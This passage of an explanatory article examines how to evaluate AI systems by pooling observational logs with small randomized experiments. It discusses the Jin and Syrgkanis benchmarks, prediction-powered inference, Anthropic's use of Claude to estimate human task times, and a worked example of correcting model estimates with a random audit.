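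The theorem describes what an evaluator could learn from unlimited data. In practice, a small experiment contains scores for only a few outputs, so the evaluator has to fit a model to predict the rest. The log can help fit that model. Jin and Syrgkanis compare six ways of fitting it, including one that uses only the experiment, one that uses only the log, and one that pools the two with a weight chosen by checking predictions against the experiment.

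These methods were tested on summaries of news articles. Each method recommended a model for each article, and its regret was how much lower the recommended model scored than the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | 2,000 log records, 20 randomized labels | 2,000 log records, 200 randomized labels | 20,000 log records, 20 randomized labels | 20,000 log records, 200 randomized labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
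| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
| Log only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Log and experiment pooled | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |

With 2,000 log records and 20 randomized labels, the log-based methods had a regret of 0.0128, lower than the 0.0170 from the experiment alone. With 200 labels, the experiment alone did slightly better, with a regret of 0.0121 against 0.0128. This fits the idea that a log is most useful when trustworthy labels are scarce.

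The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table, though. The experiment-only method ignores the log, yet with 20 labels its regret fell from 0.0170 to 0.0140 when the log grew. That change must come from chance or other differences between the runs, and it is more than half as large as the log's apparent advantage. The difference at 200 labels is much smaller. The uncorrected log also did as well as the pooled method with 2,000 records, so its confounding seems to have done little harm here. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about how well an experiment can correct a badly misleading log.

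Much of the benchmark was also artificial. The articles were real, 20 real systems wrote the summaries, and a language model scored them for qualities such as faithfulness and conciseness. But Jin and Syrgkanis invented four types of user, who weighted those qualities differently, and a rule for which system each type would choose. They then created both the log and the experiment by drawing repeatedly from the same stored summaries. Each run used about ten of the 48 articles for testing. The other 38 or so had roughly 760 summaries, so a log of 20,000 records consisted mostly of repeats. They averaged the results over 30 runs because single runs were noisy.

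A second set of results is closer to prediction-powered inference. The aim was to estimate each system's average score, using predictions from a log of 20,000 records. Correcting the predictions with randomized labels reduced the typical error from 0.048 to 0.046 with 100 labels, 0.041 with 200 and 0.031 with 800. The improvement was slow partly because 20 systems shared the labels, so each system had only about five of the first 100. For methods that had fitted their predictions to the experiment alone, the same correction added more noise than it removed.

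The best use of the log also depended on what counted as success. In a second benchmark, Jin and Syrgkanis scored stored software patches on whether they fixed the problem and on qualities such as size and focus. When the score ignored whether the patch worked, the best method used the log only to learn which features of a patch to look at, then learned the scores from the experiment. When the weight on working fixes was above about a quarter of its full value, methods that learned from the log's scores did better. Most of the differences were small, and the log and experiment were again simulated.

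### Letting a model estimate the human result

If human answers are expensive, an evaluator may be tempted to ask a model how well a person would have done. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) uses this approach to estimate time instead of accuracy. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, read 100,000 real conversations and estimated how long each task would have taken a person without AI. Anthropic compared those estimates with how long Claude and the person took together.

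Anthropic tested the method by comparing Claude's estimates for a set of software engineering tasks with people's own estimates and with tracked completion times. It described the accuracy as promising but noted that Claude lacks information about users' expertise, ways of working and constraints. The tracked times are the better check because people can badly misjudge how long work takes, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

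Even the tracked times can't validate the estimates for all 100,000 conversations, because software tasks may be easier to judge than legal or teaching tasks, and people choose which tasks to bring to Claude. If Claude overestimates how long a person would take to write a contract, reading more conversations about contracts won't correct the error.

Anthropic's estimates of time spent with AI are also incomplete because they leave out time users spend outside the conversation, including time checking Claude's work. In its *Economic Index June 2026 report*, the company acknowledged that it had been unable to see Claude's effects outside user sessions, and it reported first results from a survey launched in April. A survey can reveal work that the transcripts miss, but it still relies on people's impressions.

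Later estimates used the same approach. For Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report, Claude estimated how long a person would need alone and how long the person and AI needed together, according to a passage quoted by UNLEASH (2026), a human-resources publication. Anthropic's March 2026 report built on the same measures with newer conversations. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used transcripts from coding agents to estimate the ratio of time without AI to time with AI. A spot check of 100 messages from the study's most advanced user found no obvious cases where the agent's messages had been mistaken for the user's. This supports the record of who typed what, but it doesn't test the estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI.

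The January report also shows that these estimates depend heavily on whether the AI completed the task. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that when companies used Claude through its API, it succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks under an hour and 45% of tasks over five hours. Accounting for failures halved Anthropic's estimate of the productivity gain. The estimated time a person would need for a task is a fair measure of the time the AI saved only if the AI's work can replace the person's.

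Using a model to estimate whether a person would have been right is even riskier, because the model may predict that the items it finds difficult are also difficult for people. In the running example, suppose it predicts that the person would succeed on exactly the delegated items that the AI got right. It would correctly estimate her accuracy at 87.5%, but its predictions would imply that no items were misallocated, when 90 were. An evaluator who checked only the average would conclude that the model was accurate.

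Model estimates can still serve as the predictions in prediction-powered inference. Suppose a company has delegated 10,000 tickets to AI, and a model estimates that a person would take an average of 60 minutes on each. The company picks 100 of these tickets at random and has staff do them without AI. The model's estimates for those 100 average 62 minutes, but the staff average 41. The company therefore subtracts the 21-minute difference from 60 and estimates that a person would average 39 minutes per ticket across all 10,000.

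If the AI and the staff who check its work take a total of 20 minutes per ticket, the time saved is 49%, not the 67% the model alone implies. If the estimated and actual times each have a standard deviation of 40 minutes and their correlation is 0.7, the 39-minute figure has a margin of about six minutes. Using only the 100 timed tickets, without the model's estimates, would give a margin of about eight. Without the audit, the company's estimate would have been 21 minutes per ticket too high.
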